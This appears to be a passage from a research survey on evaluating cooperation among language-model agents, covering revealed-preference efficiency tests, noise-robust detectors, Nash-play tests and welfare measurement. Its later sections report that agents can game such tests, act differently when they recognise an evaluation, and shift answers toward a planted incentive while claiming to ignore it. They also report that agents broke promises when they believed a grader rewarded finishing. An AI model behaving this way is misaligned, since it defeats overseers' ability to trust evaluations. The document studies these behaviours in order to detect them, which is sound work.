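The distance also depends only on the worst violation, so one slip in twenty rounds can produce the same distance as constant inconsistency. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a useful complement, the Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of an agent's choices that together satisfy GARP. If removing one round out of twenty would restore consistency, the index is 0.95.

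### Allowing for noisy data

Measurement errors can make an efficient group fail. Suppose the evaluator records x_t^i + ε_t^i, where ε_t^i is a random error with a known distribution. Snow and Krishnamurthy compare the distance in the recorded data with the largest distance that the errors could have caused:

Ψ = the maximum, over members i and pairs of different rounds s and t, of p_t·(ε_t^i − ε_s^i)

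If the true choices satisfy the inequalities, the recorded ones satisfy them once r is as large as Ψ. An efficient group's measured distance therefore never exceeds Ψ. The evaluator doesn't know the errors in the recorded choices, but can simulate errors many times to estimate how likely Ψ is to exceed the measured distance. The detector rejects efficiency if this probability is at most a chosen level γ. The chance of a false alarm (rejecting an efficient group) is then at most γ.

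For example, suppose firm A is the only member, the evaluator measures its distance as 2 tokens, and each recorded quantity has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25 hours. Ψ then exceeds 2 about 1% of the time, so the detector rejects efficiency at γ = 5%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 hours, Ψ exceeds 2 about 21% of the time, so the detector does not reject efficiency.

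Adding members also makes rejection harder, because Ψ is the largest error effect across the group. With ten firms and the smaller error, Ψ exceeds 2 about 11% of the time, so the evaluator would accept the group as efficient even though the evidence against firm A hasn't changed.

The guarantee limits how often the test rejects efficient groups, but not how often it passes inefficient ones. Snow and Krishnamurthy studied false passes in simulations with three agents, two goods and ten rounds. For coordinating agents, the estimated probability stayed at 1 across the noise levels they tried. For agents choosing at random, it rose with the noise, so more of them would pass. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest setting γ close to 1 when noise is low, to reject more inefficient groups. But the theorem then allows a false-alarm rate of almost 1, so the evaluator would be relying on the simulations instead.

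Noise also makes the reconstructed utilities less reliable, so Snow and Krishnamurthy choose the utilities that minimise the worst expected violation across noise distributions close to the observed data. When the noise had a variance of 1, this reduced their measure of worst-case error from 6.5 to 5.7 and the average error from 6.0 to 5.1.

In the 2022 simulations, Snow and colleagues also used random choices for comparison, and 5 of 100 random datasets passed the test. Random choice is a sensible control for inconsistency, but neither study includes a group whose members each competently pursue their own interests.

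### Why independent buyers also pass

Suppose two firms each have their own tokens, and each firm's assistant buys whatever suits that firm best, ignoring the other firm. Without noise, this group would always pass the test. By Afriat's theorem, each firm's choices satisfy its own set of inequalities, and these are exactly the ones in the group test. Once the evaluator observes every member's share, the test amounts to checking GARP separately for each member, whether or not the members have ever communicated.

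The reverse direction shows why this is enough for efficiency. Suppose the inequalities hold, and give member i a weight of 1/λ_t^i in round t. By construction, its reconstructed utility satisfies

U^i(x)/λ_t^i ≤ u_t^i/λ_t^i + p_t·(x − x_t^i).

Summing this over the members shows that any division costing no more than the observed one has a weighted sum of utilities of at most Σ u_t^i/λ_t^i. The observed division reaches this bound, so it is optimal for the weights 1/λ_t^i.

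The test correctly classes independent buyers at common prices as efficient, as the first welfare theorem implies. Efficiency is therefore not evidence of coordination. Snow and Krishnamurthy say the test can show whether drones are coordinating or whether "independent, uncoordinated policies" could explain their behaviour, but it can't do this if those policies each maximise a utility function of the drone's own share.

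A pass also doesn't imply that the members share fairly. If firm A spends the entire budget on itself in every round and chooses consistently, the group passes even though firm B gets nothing. Firm B's inequalities hold when all its values of u are equal.

### Whether the weights may change

The weights in this proof can differ between rounds, but Snow and Krishnamurthy state their 2025 theorem for constant weights. The inequalities are not sufficient for that stronger claim, as this example shows.

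| Prices (day, night) | Firm A gets | Firm B gets | Total | Cost of total | Cost of the other round's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2, 1 | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

Firm A buys only night-time hours and firm B buys only daytime hours. Each firm's choices are consistent, so the group passes the test. But if the firms' utilities had fixed weights, the group would have a single ranking of joint outcomes. In each round, the group could have bought the other round's outcome and had 2 tokens left, so that ranking would have to place each outcome above the other, which is impossible.

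Letting the weights change between rounds resolves the contradiction. Suppose firm A's utility is the logarithm of its night-time hours and firm B's is the logarithm of its daytime hours. The choices are optimal if firm A has four times firm B's weight in the first round and a quarter of firm B's weight in the second. Both Krishnamurthy and Snow et al. let the weights vary, and the theorem holds in that form.

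An evaluator who wants to test for fixed weights can require all members to have the same λ in each round. In the example, adding the two firms' inequalities then gives the same contradiction as before, so the group fails. Some independent buyers still pass this stricter test. If each firm always spends 10 of its own tokens and has utility log a + log b, then λ is 0.2 for both firms in every round.

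The totals in the table are the same contradictory bundles that firm A received in the failing case. If the evaluator knows only the totals, the group passes, because this division between two firms could explain them. The test is therefore much weaker when individual shares are unknown. Partial information about the shares can help, and Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen cover the use of this "assignable quantity" information in a review of the household methods. Snow and colleagues assume that the observer knows the total and a minimum for each member, then use a mixed-integer program to search for a division that passes.

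### Shared goods and effects on others

Independent buyers are efficient here because what one firm buys neither helps nor harms the other. Social dilemmas arise when one party's choices do help or harm others, so the evaluator needs a task with shared goods or side effects to distinguish cooperation from market behaviour.

Suppose both firms use a backup service, where G hours are worth 4√G tokens to each firm and each hour costs 1 token. If the service covered only one firm, its assistant would buy 4 hours, because the next hour would be worth slightly less than it costs. When the service covers both firms, selfish assistants still buy 4 hours between them, since neither counts the other firm's benefit, while assistants that maximise the firms' combined gain buy 16.

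An evaluator can test two assistants for cooperation without knowing their utility functions. The evaluator first lets each assistant buy a service that covers only its own firm, then offers them one that covers both firms. If their total purchase of the shared service equals the larger of the two separate purchases, the assistants are probably free-riding. If the total is well above that, at least one of them is taking the other firm's benefit into account. The reason could be an agreement, concern for the other firm or an instruction, so the evaluator would still need the earlier controls to tell which.

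The evaluator can make a similar comparison with side effects. If one firm's jobs slow down the other's, the evaluator can run the task once with this interference and once without it. If an assistant buys fewer hours only when they harm the other firm, it is responding to that harm, as long as the interference doesn't also change what the hours are worth to its own firm.

The test can miss harmful side effects, which is a problem when it is used to set a system's rules, as Snow and Krishnamurthy propose in the 2026 paper. They extend the test to agents that randomise and to more general constraints, and use an algorithm to adjust the rules until the Pareto gap is as small as possible. When the gap is zero, they describe the agents' behaviour as consistent with social optimality, meaning that it maximises the agents' total utility for some set of utility functions.

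However, those need not be the agents' actual utility functions. Suppose each machine hour lets a firm complete one job but produces heat that prevents the other firm from completing two. Selfish assistants buy as many hours as they can, even though both firms would be better off if neither bought any. If the assistants consistently buy the cheapest hours, utility functions that ignore the heat fit their choices perfectly. The gap is then zero, so nothing prompts the algorithm to change the rules.

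### Testing for Nash play

Another approach is to test a rival explanation directly, namely that the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium. Krishnamurthy describes a test, due to the economist Rahul Deb, for Nash play in concave potential games. In a potential game, a single function V rises whenever a player gains by changing only its own action. The choices fit some game of this kind exactly when there are numbers φ_t and positive numbers λ_t^i such that, for all pairs of rounds,

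φ_s − φ_t ≤ Σ λ_t^i p_t·(x_s^i − x_t^i),

where the sum runs over the members. This replaces each member's separate inequality with one for the whole group. A member's contradiction can therefore disappear if another member's choices offset it. The table applies both tests to the same prices as before.

| Firm A's bundles | Firm B's bundles | Efficiency test | Nash test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), then (3, 4) | (4, 3), then (3, 4) | passes | passes |
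| (2, 4), then (4, 2) | (4, 3), then (3, 4) | fails | passes |
| (2, 4), then (4, 2) | (2, 4), then (4, 2) | fails | fails |

In the middle row, firm A's contradiction contributes −2λ to the right-hand side and firm B's choices contribute +λ. With λ = 1 for firm A and λ = 3 for firm B, the right-hand side is 1 in both directions, so setting both φs to 0 works. Firm A may have changed its mind because firm B bought something different. The efficiency test rules out this explanation by assuming that each firm cares only about its own hours.

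Any set of choices that passes this efficiency test also passes the Nash test. If every member satisfies its own inequalities, summing them with φ_t = Σ u_t^i gives the Nash inequality. With private goods and observed shares, an evaluator therefore can't use the two tests to show that a group is cooperating rather than playing a Nash equilibrium.

Krishnamurthy presents both tests as ways to identify coordination, but cooperation is often supposed to improve on Nash play, such as two selfish assistants both claiming the machine.

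Testing for Nash play without assuming a potential game may not help either. Krishnamurthy warns that the test's conditions for general games may always hold. If an agent's utility can depend in any way on the other agents' choices, an evaluator can attribute every change in its choices to a change in theirs.

Tests that include shared goods are more promising, because cooperative and selfish agents then want different total amounts of those goods. *Degrees of Cooperation in Household Consumption Models* takes a similar approach to households, using revealed preference.

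### What the test needs from language-model agents

To use the efficiency test on language-model agents, an evaluator needs a task in which the agents divide measurable quantities at prices that vary enough for the budget lines to cross. If the task includes shared goods or side effects and the utility functions are unrestricted, the evaluator also needs more observations than there are agents. Otherwise the group can't fail the test, just as a couple can't fail the household test with only two purchases.

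The evaluator can choose the prices adaptively. For a single agent with noisy choices, Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm that reduces false passes, where inconsistent choices pass the test. It nudges all the prices in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, estimates the false-pass rate each time, and moves the prices in the direction with the lower rate. An evaluator could tune the prices on simulated agents before running any expensive models.

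The evaluator must also record each agent's share. This is easy when assistants buy hours for separate firms, but harder when several agents edit the same file or use the same search results. For shared goods, the evaluator should record each agent's contribution as well as the total.

The agents' preferences must stay the same from round to round. Buchanan and Foster found that changing only the format of a question can substantially shift a model's estimated preferences. If the wording changes along with the prices, a group may fail the test because a member's preferences changed, even if the group divided its budget efficiently every time. Giving each agent a fixed role and starting a new conversation each round, as in the single-agent test, reduces this risk.

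It also makes sense to test each agent alone on the same kind of budget. If an assistant contradicts itself when it buys only for its own firm, a failure by the group is weak evidence of poor cooperation. If all the assistants are consistent alone but the group fails, working together changed their choices, perhaps because they influenced one another's preferences or failed to agree on a sensible division.

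The evaluator can log purchases exactly, so most of the noise comes from the agents' own randomness. The 2025 detector isn't designed for this, because it treats the errors as separate from the choices. The 2026 version fits better because it applies the inequalities to each agent's average behaviour over repeated runs, which for ordinary prices means its average bundle. Averages can mislead, though, because an assistant that randomly buys either 10 daytime or 10 night-time hours looks the same as one that always buys 5 of each, even if its firm can use only a balanced mix.

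An agent might also choose in ways meant to hide its preferences. Krishnamurthy describes how a sensor that knows its own utility function can do this by making choices that only barely satisfy Afriat's inequalities, though it then performs slightly worse. The method requires the agent to solve a difficult optimisation problem, and Krishnamurthy demonstrates it for radars, not language models. But an agent that recognises the test could use a simpler strategy, such as buying the same balanced bundle for its firm whenever it can afford it. It would pass the test, and the evaluator would learn little about how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

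## Checking whether inferred preferences predict behaviour elsewhere

A preference inferred in one setting summarises an agent's choices there. It supports a claim about cooperation only if it also predicts what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose an assistant working for one of two firms answers questions about dividing time on a shared machine, and its answers imply that it values both firms' jobs equally. If it then claims every slot for its own firm when it runs the real machine, the inferred preference fits its answers but does not predict its behaviour.

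Several recent studies have tested whether language models' inferred preferences predict their behaviour elsewhere. The preferences predict some kinds of behaviour well and others hardly at all.

### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had. The outcomes came from four lists: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 60 humans at the top of the animal list and saving one jellyfish at the bottom. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

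Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won a competition. Zhou and Ackerman wrote these prompts in pairs that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes. Further comparisons tested whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the writing.

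| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| highly ranked outcome | low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| instruction to try hard | no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| harmful outcome | no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These shares exclude ties. In the first comparison, 54% of the 8,400 pairs were ties, so counting each tie as half a win would lower the share to about 50.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from the preferred outcome, while 25 showed a clear benefit from the instruction to try hard.

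The comparison with the instruction makes the null result informative, because it shows that the models could write better than they usually did and that the judges could tell. Allowing the models to reason before writing their essays did not make the preferred outcomes more effective, and larger differences in utility did not reliably lead to more wins. The 10% of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%. With about 390 decided comparisons, that rate would be surprising for a single group chosen in advance, but it is less surprising for the highest of ten groups. Repeating the experiment with only the most extreme pairs would be worthwhile.

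For these models and tasks, the study rules out anything more than a small average effect of preferred rewards on quality. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an assistant will work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. An assistant might rank "3 jobs for each firm" above "5 for mine and none for theirs" and still take no extra care when preparing firm B's data.

However, a preference could affect behaviour in ways other than changing the quality of work. Yielding a slot is a choice between outcomes, so it is much more like the questions used to fit the utilities than like writing an essay. The result for harmful outcomes also shows that consequences can affect quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, and did not use the models' own rankings. An assistant might likewise do worse work when the work would hurt another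 firm, even if it doesn't do better when the work would help.

The models may also have doubted that an essay could save lives. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *do llms have desires*, a reader noted that it is hard to tell a model that lives depend on an essay while keeping the task realistic. One of the study's authors agreed that it is difficult to balance realism against hinting at the behaviour the researchers want. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of their cost.

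### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences predict advice much better than they predict effort. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which entity they preferred in every possible pair from a set of 72 potential donation recipients. In separate conversations, they measured how the models treated the same entities when helping a user. The table shows the range of correlations across the five models.

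| Behaviour | Correlation with preferences |
|---|---|
| advises a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| divides a user's $100,000 between 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| refuses more often to advise on less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| answers more reading questions correctly for preferred entities | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The first result is the strongest but also the least surprising, because "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are similar questions. The second prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

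Many evaluations repeat a question until the model gives a valid answer and discard the failed attempts. Slama and colleagues counted the attempts and found that all five models refused more often when asked about less-preferred entities. Three of the models also explained their refusals differently, attributing 96–99% of those about the most-preferred entities to donations being a personal decision, compared with 51–61% for the least-preferred. An assistant on the shared machine could similarly cite a security rule more often when firm B asks for help than when its own firm does, and an evaluator who kept only the completed requests would miss this.

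Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to the reading questions would win money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no significant relationship. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in fewer than two models would be no evidence that it generalises, two would be weak evidence, three moderate and four or more strong, so this result counted as weak evidence. They found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten entities per model and could easily have missed a small effect.

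Values can bias a model's answer when the answer determines the outcome, even if they don't affect the model's effort. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that triggered the donation.

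In most of these tests, Betley and colleagues inferred the values from the same behaviour they were meant to explain. An experiment on leisure activities comes closer to testing a prediction, because the researchers first asked the models which activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to break a tie between two activities at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This differs from Zhou and Ackerman's result, perhaps because the models were different or because completing a transfer benefits the recipient more directly than winning an essay competition does.

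### What models endorse and what they choose

A model may also endorse a principle and then depart from it in a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, called the general answer a stated preference and the choice in a concrete scenario a revealed one. They wrote 23 general questions, put each to the models in ten wordings, and compared the answers with choices in related scenarios. One of their measures is

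D = |P(principle given the scenario) − P(principle)|.

For example, if an assistant endorses equal shares in 9 of 10 wordings of the general question but divides jobs equally in only half the scenarios, D is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average D was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models. GPT-4.1's average was 0.62 on questions about reciprocity and 0.20 on those about equality and fairness, so the reliability of its stated principles depended heavily on the subject.

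These figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by swerving and hitting one other person or, in another version, two. A model that chooses to hit one person but not two may have a consistent view about how many deaths are too many, but the measure counts its refusal to hit two as a deviation. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. A model can answer yes as a description of people without having that preference itself.

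Some framing effects are also reasonable. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models chose a premium product 248% more often when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal purchase, and 36% more often when the payment came from a gift card rather than a checking account. A special treat is a good reason to buy something better, so the first effect need not be an error. The gift card effect is harder to justify, although similar changes affect people too. Before counting a framing effect as an inconsistency, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the new description gives the agent a reason to choose differently.

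The revealed choices in Gu and colleagues' study were still answers to hypothetical questions. Abels and colleagues compared such answers with behaviour in games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen standard economics tasks for measuring preferences, such as dividing money and paying to protect the environment. The models also played three social dilemmas with a scripted partner. In one they contributed to a public good, in another they paid to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out.

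Without any instructions about what to value, all three models appeared to weight their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the fifteen tasks. In every game, however, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. In the earlier model of the shared machine, this gap is the difference between w = 1, where the assistant always yields, and w = 0, where it always claims. The gap persisted in the last round, when there was no future to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

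The researchers gave the models 23 sets of instructions about what to value, estimated their preferences and decision-making habits in one of three games, and used those estimates to predict choices in the other two. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model followed its instructions perfectly. But each model had the same instructions in every game, which may account for some of the consistency, so the result is weaker evidence about preferences that a model has without being told.

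The effect of the instructions also varied between games. When Abels and colleagues told the models to value only the environment, the estimated weight on the environment averaged 0.99 in the game about avoiding a shared loss but 0.42 in the one about the shared resource. An evaluator who used only the first game would have greatly overestimated how well the models followed this instruction.

### The case against relying on simulated dilemmas

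Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma is poor evidence of how agents will behave in the real world. The games are too simple, and adding detail makes it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. A game's wording can influence an agent more than its payoffs do. The models' training data probably also included discussions of the famous games, so an assistant that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be repeating what people have written about it.

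Tilli also argues that current language-model agents pursue goals too weakly for their choices to show strategic intentions. If an assistant yields because it cannot work out how to take advantage of its partner, the result may reassure the evaluator only until a more capable model replaces the assistant. Tilli's argument relies on research from 2024 and has become less convincing as a general description, because OpenAI's agents divided up work and coordinated over many steps towards a goal in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The argument still applies wherever an agent doesn't understand the particular game.

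Tilli proposes studying separately the properties that lead to cooperation. Some experiments would measure how much of a property an agent has, and others how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. Her initial list has 27 properties in five groups: agents' motives, their understanding of themselves and others, communication and commitments, social norms, and strategic behaviour. She doesn't claim that all of them are desirable.

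This approach lets an evaluator test one property with many different tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from the effects of wording or reasoning ability. Tilli also expects such tasks to be harder for agents to recognise as evaluations, at least in some cases.

She is unsure how much the approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties, and whether neglecting an important one would make past analysis obsolete. Suppose, in the shared machine example, that an evaluator correctly finds that an assistant gives the other firm's jobs a weight of 0.5. With that weight, the assistant's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to claim, so an evaluator who measured the weight but not that belief could not predict the choice.

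Abels and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Their fifteen tasks also measured preferences largely in isolation, and the estimates carried over poorly to games in which several aims competed. Tilli suggests using simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with particular properties behave as predicted, which seems a better use of the dilemmas than scoring cooperation directly.

### Agents that recognise a test

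Tilli also objects that agents may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Suppose an assistant always yields when it recognises a test and yields half the time otherwise. If it recognises 60% of the tests, it will yield in 80% of all tests, and the evaluator will substantially overestimate how often it yields in normal use.

Models released in 2026 still have this problem. Betley and colleagues report that recent model cards for Claude, in which Anthropic publishes its own test results, describe high honesty overall but list exceptions related to the models' awareness of graders and evaluations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew that an automated scorer was evaluating them.

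An assistant's beliefs about the grader could make it more or less cooperative. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late copy of o3 broke its promise much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. During a test, an assistant might yield more if it thinks the evaluator wants cooperation, and less if it thinks the evaluator is scoring its own firm's jobs.

A model may still be influenced by a set-up that it has noticed is suspicious. In one run of the giraffe test, a summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning described the donation as "an attempt to manipulate my answer downward" and included a plan to give an honest estimate. The model then lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, just under the 40 million threshold below which the good cause would get the money. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's statement that it is ignoring the set-up.

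An evaluator can estimate how recognising a test affects the assistant's choices by running the same choice in three versions: one that says it is a test, one that says nothing about it, and one that includes realistic details such as past messages and ordinary file names. If the assistant yields more often when told it is being tested, the evaluator should expect the unlabelled version to overstate how often it yields in use. Similar rates across all three versions offer some reassurance, though the assistant may have recognised every version as a test.

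### A procedure for testing an estimate

An evaluator can test an inferred preference by using it to predict choices that played no part in the estimate.

1. Restate the same choice in several wordings, and reverse the order of the options. The payoffs and the situation stay the same, so the assistant's choice should too.
2. Disguise the game with a new story that avoids words such as "cooperate" and the payoffs of textbook examples. In a separate conversation, ask the model whether the story resembles a known game.
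3. Change the stakes. Multiply every payoff by the same number, and separately change how much the assistant must give up to help.
4. Write down a prediction for each new case before running it, including the cases where the estimate makes no prediction.
5. Report the share of predictions that held, separately for each kind of change.

For example, the three offers in the earlier test of giving implied that the assistant's weight w was between 0.5 and 0.8. If w is constant, the assistant should help whenever its side would give up less than half of what the other side would gain, and refuse when its side would give up more than 80%.

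| New case | Own side gives up | Other side gains | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| slot that the other assistant has claimed, reworded | 1 job | 4 jobs | helps |
| two laboratories share a telescope | 1 hour | 4 hours | helps |
| same machine, ten times as many jobs | 10 jobs | 40 jobs | helps |
| two newspapers share a fact-checker | 3 articles | 2 articles | refuses |
| slot that the other assistant has yielded | 2 jobs | 3 jobs | none |

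The disguise needs some care because an hour on a telescope may matter more or less to an assistant than a finished job. If both sides receive the same thing, that difference affects them equally, and the prediction still follows from the constant weight. A story where one side loses money and the other loses medical treatment would be a poor disguise, because the assistant would have a good reason to choose differently.

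A high share of correct predictions can also come from an unbalanced test. If 30 of 40 predictions are that the assistant will help, an assistant that always helps will match 75% of them, whatever weight it puts on others. With 20 predictions that it will help and 20 that it won't, it would match only half. Evaluators should balance the predictions and report how well a simple rule such as "always helps" would have done.

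Suppose 30 of 40 balanced predictions hold. If the cases are independent, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 86%. Repeating one case many times gives a better estimate of the assistant's choice in that case, but it doesn't test more predictions. The total can also hide differences between types of case. Suppose 18 of 20 predictions held when the evaluator reworded the choice, and 12 of 20 held when the evaluator disguised the game. The inferred preferences then predict choices about scheduling the machine well across different wordings, but do little better than a coin toss in the disguised games.

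When a prediction fails, the evaluator should check whether the preference could have shown up in the new case. Zhou and Ackerman did this by telling the models to try hard. Here, the evaluator could tell the assistant to value both sides equally. If the assistant still won't give up 1 hour so that the other laboratory gains 4, it may have misunderstood the story, and the failed prediction is weak evidence about its preferences. The evaluator should report refusals to take part separately. If they are more common when the other side would benefit, they may reflect the preference being measured.

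## Measuring social welfare from inferred preferences

An evaluator who has inferred preferences, and checked that they predict behaviour, can use them to measure how well a group did. The relevant preferences are usually the principals', so in the shared machine example the evaluator needs to know what each firm wants. The evaluator might infer this from a manager's past choices or use a language model's estimates. Either way, one firm's preferences may contradict one another, and different firms' preferences have no common scale.

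### When one party's choices conflict

Suppose firm A's manager books slots on the machine, and the ranking depends on how the booking form describes them.

| What the form describes | Manager's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| jobs each slot would finish | morning, noon, night |
| jobs each slot would delay | noon, morning, night |

Both forms offer the same slots, but the manager picks morning over noon on one and noon over morning on the other, so no single ranking fits the manager's choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a rule for such cases: x is better than y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The manager never picks the night slot when morning or noon is available, so both are better than night. The rule leaves morning and noon unranked because the manager has picked each when the other was available.

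Within each form, the manager's choices follow a consistent ranking. Bernheim and Rangel prove that in cases like this, where the chooser faces the same sets of options under every framing, their rule amounts to treating each framing as a separate person and applying the Pareto criterion. By this rule, morning is better than night because the manager prefers it on both forms.

The rule also works for people whose choices follow no consistent ranking, because it can't produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked morning above noon, noon above night, and night above morning. Then the manager would never choose noon when morning is available, night when noon is, or morning when night is. If all three were available, the manager couldn't choose any of them. But the manager has to choose something, so the three rankings can't all hold.

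This argument requires the evaluator to know what the manager would choose from all three slots. Many experiments on language models' preferences ask only about pairs, and the answers can be circular, which would leave no best option. If a manager gives circular answers about pairs but picks morning from all three, the rule ranks morning above noon and noon above night, and leaves morning and night unranked. Morning is then the only slot with no other slot ranked above it.

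Calling x better than y only if the manager never picks y when x is available is too strict for people or models that make random slips. A manager who picks the night slot by mistake 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 choices. An evaluator could instead call x better than y if the manager picks y at most 10% of the time whenever x is available. This still excludes short cycles. In a cycle of five options, the manager would pick each one at most 10% of the time when all five are available, but those shares add up to at most 50%, and they must add up to 100%. Only cycles of ten or more options are possible.

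The evaluator also has to decide what counts as framing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would change if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. A night slot is still at night whoever books it, so the time of day is part of the option. The wording of the form matters only to the person who fills it in, so it is framing.

Testing more framings can only remove rankings, so an evaluator who tries fifty wordings may be left with very few rankings. The evaluator may have good reason to ignore some wordings. For example, if managers often misread the form about delayed jobs, the evaluator could drop it and would then rank morning above noon. Bernheim and Rangel allow such exclusions but want evaluators to state them openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria.

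A more serious limitation of the rule as a measure of welfare is that it never overrules a choice the evaluator counts as relevant. If the manager avoids the noon slot on both forms because they falsely believe electricity costs more at noon, the rule ranks noon below the other slots. The evaluator has to find such mistakes in some other way.

### Asking a language model what a person would pay

An evaluator could describe the firm's priorities to a language model and ask how much the firm would pay for each outcome, instead of observing a manager's choices. Suppose the model estimates that firm B would pay up to $500 for the morning slot and $300 for the night slot. These estimates imply that getting the morning slot instead of the night slot is worth $200 to firm B, but the model outputs $80 when the evaluator asks directly how much extra firm B would pay for it.

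The choice of estimate matters if firm A would gain $150 from having the morning slot instead of the night slot. If the morning slot goes to the firm that gains more from it, firm B gets it under the first estimate and firm A gets it under the second, although neither firm's description has changed.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for contradictions of this kind. Each model read short descriptions of a person's priorities, such as keeping a fare low, and answered questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One type of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another offer. If the person's utility is the value of the item minus its price, the two types of answer must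 agree.

The researchers asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers to reduce the effect of random variation. They then assigned the items the dollar values that best fit all the answers. In all nine combinations of product type and description, five of the six models gave answers that no set of values could fit, even allowing for random variation. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, did so in four combinations.

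| Measure | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| average error of the best fit, flights and apartments | 1.6–6.1% of the price |
| average error of the best fit, hotels | 18.9–44.9% of the price |
| pairs where the two question types gave significantly different amounts | 41.7–87.5% |
| pairs where they clearly favoured opposite offers | 2.1–12.5% |

The hotel results aren't directly comparable with the others. For each description, the fit had only three hotel values to explain 23 average answers, while in the other domains it had about 20 values to explain 38 or 39.

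The models' valuations were also inconsistent when a large change was split into small steps. For example, the value of cutting a flight from eight hours to five should equal the sum of the values of the smaller cuts that make it up. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average discrepancy was 8.3% of the price with two steps and 36.2% with sixteen. Every model was less consistent with sixteen steps than with two, although the test covered only four large changes.

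The two types of question seldom clearly favoured opposite offers, but they often gave different amounts, which is a problem because measuring social welfare requires adding those amounts up. An evaluator who uses a model for this should ask both types of question and check whether the conclusion depends on which answers are used. In the example, firm B should get the morning slot on either estimate if firm A would gain only $60, but the answer is unclear if firm A would gain $150.

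Ford and colleagues had no human data, so they couldn't tell which answers were closer to what people want, or whether people would contradict themselves as often. Their test also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same, which may not hold for a firm near its spending limit. A model could also pass the test while being consistently wrong about the firm. Where possible, the evaluator should check some of the estimates with the firms.

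### Adding up utilities that have no common scale

Suppose each firm's choices are consistent, and the evaluator has inferred a cardinal utility function for each firm from its choices between gambles. The firms must agree on one of three schedules. Schedule a is best for firm B, c is best for firm A, and b is a compromise. The evaluator first scales each firm's utilities so that its worst schedule has utility 0 and its best has utility 1.

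| | a | b | c | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's utility | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | c |
| Firm B's utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | a |
| Sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | b |
| Sum, with B's utilities × 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 1 | a |
| Nash product | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | b |
| Nash product, with B's utilities × 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | b |
| Nash product, with B's utilities + 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | c |

Multiplying firm B's utilities by ten doesn't change its choices, but it changes the outcome with the highest sum of utilities from b to a. The outcome with the highest Nash product is b both before and after the rescaling.

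Adding 1 to firm B's utilities doesn't affect its choices either, but the product then favours c because the calculation still uses 0 as firm B's disagreement point. If the evaluator also raises the disagreement point to 1, firm B's gains over it are the same as before and the product favours b again.

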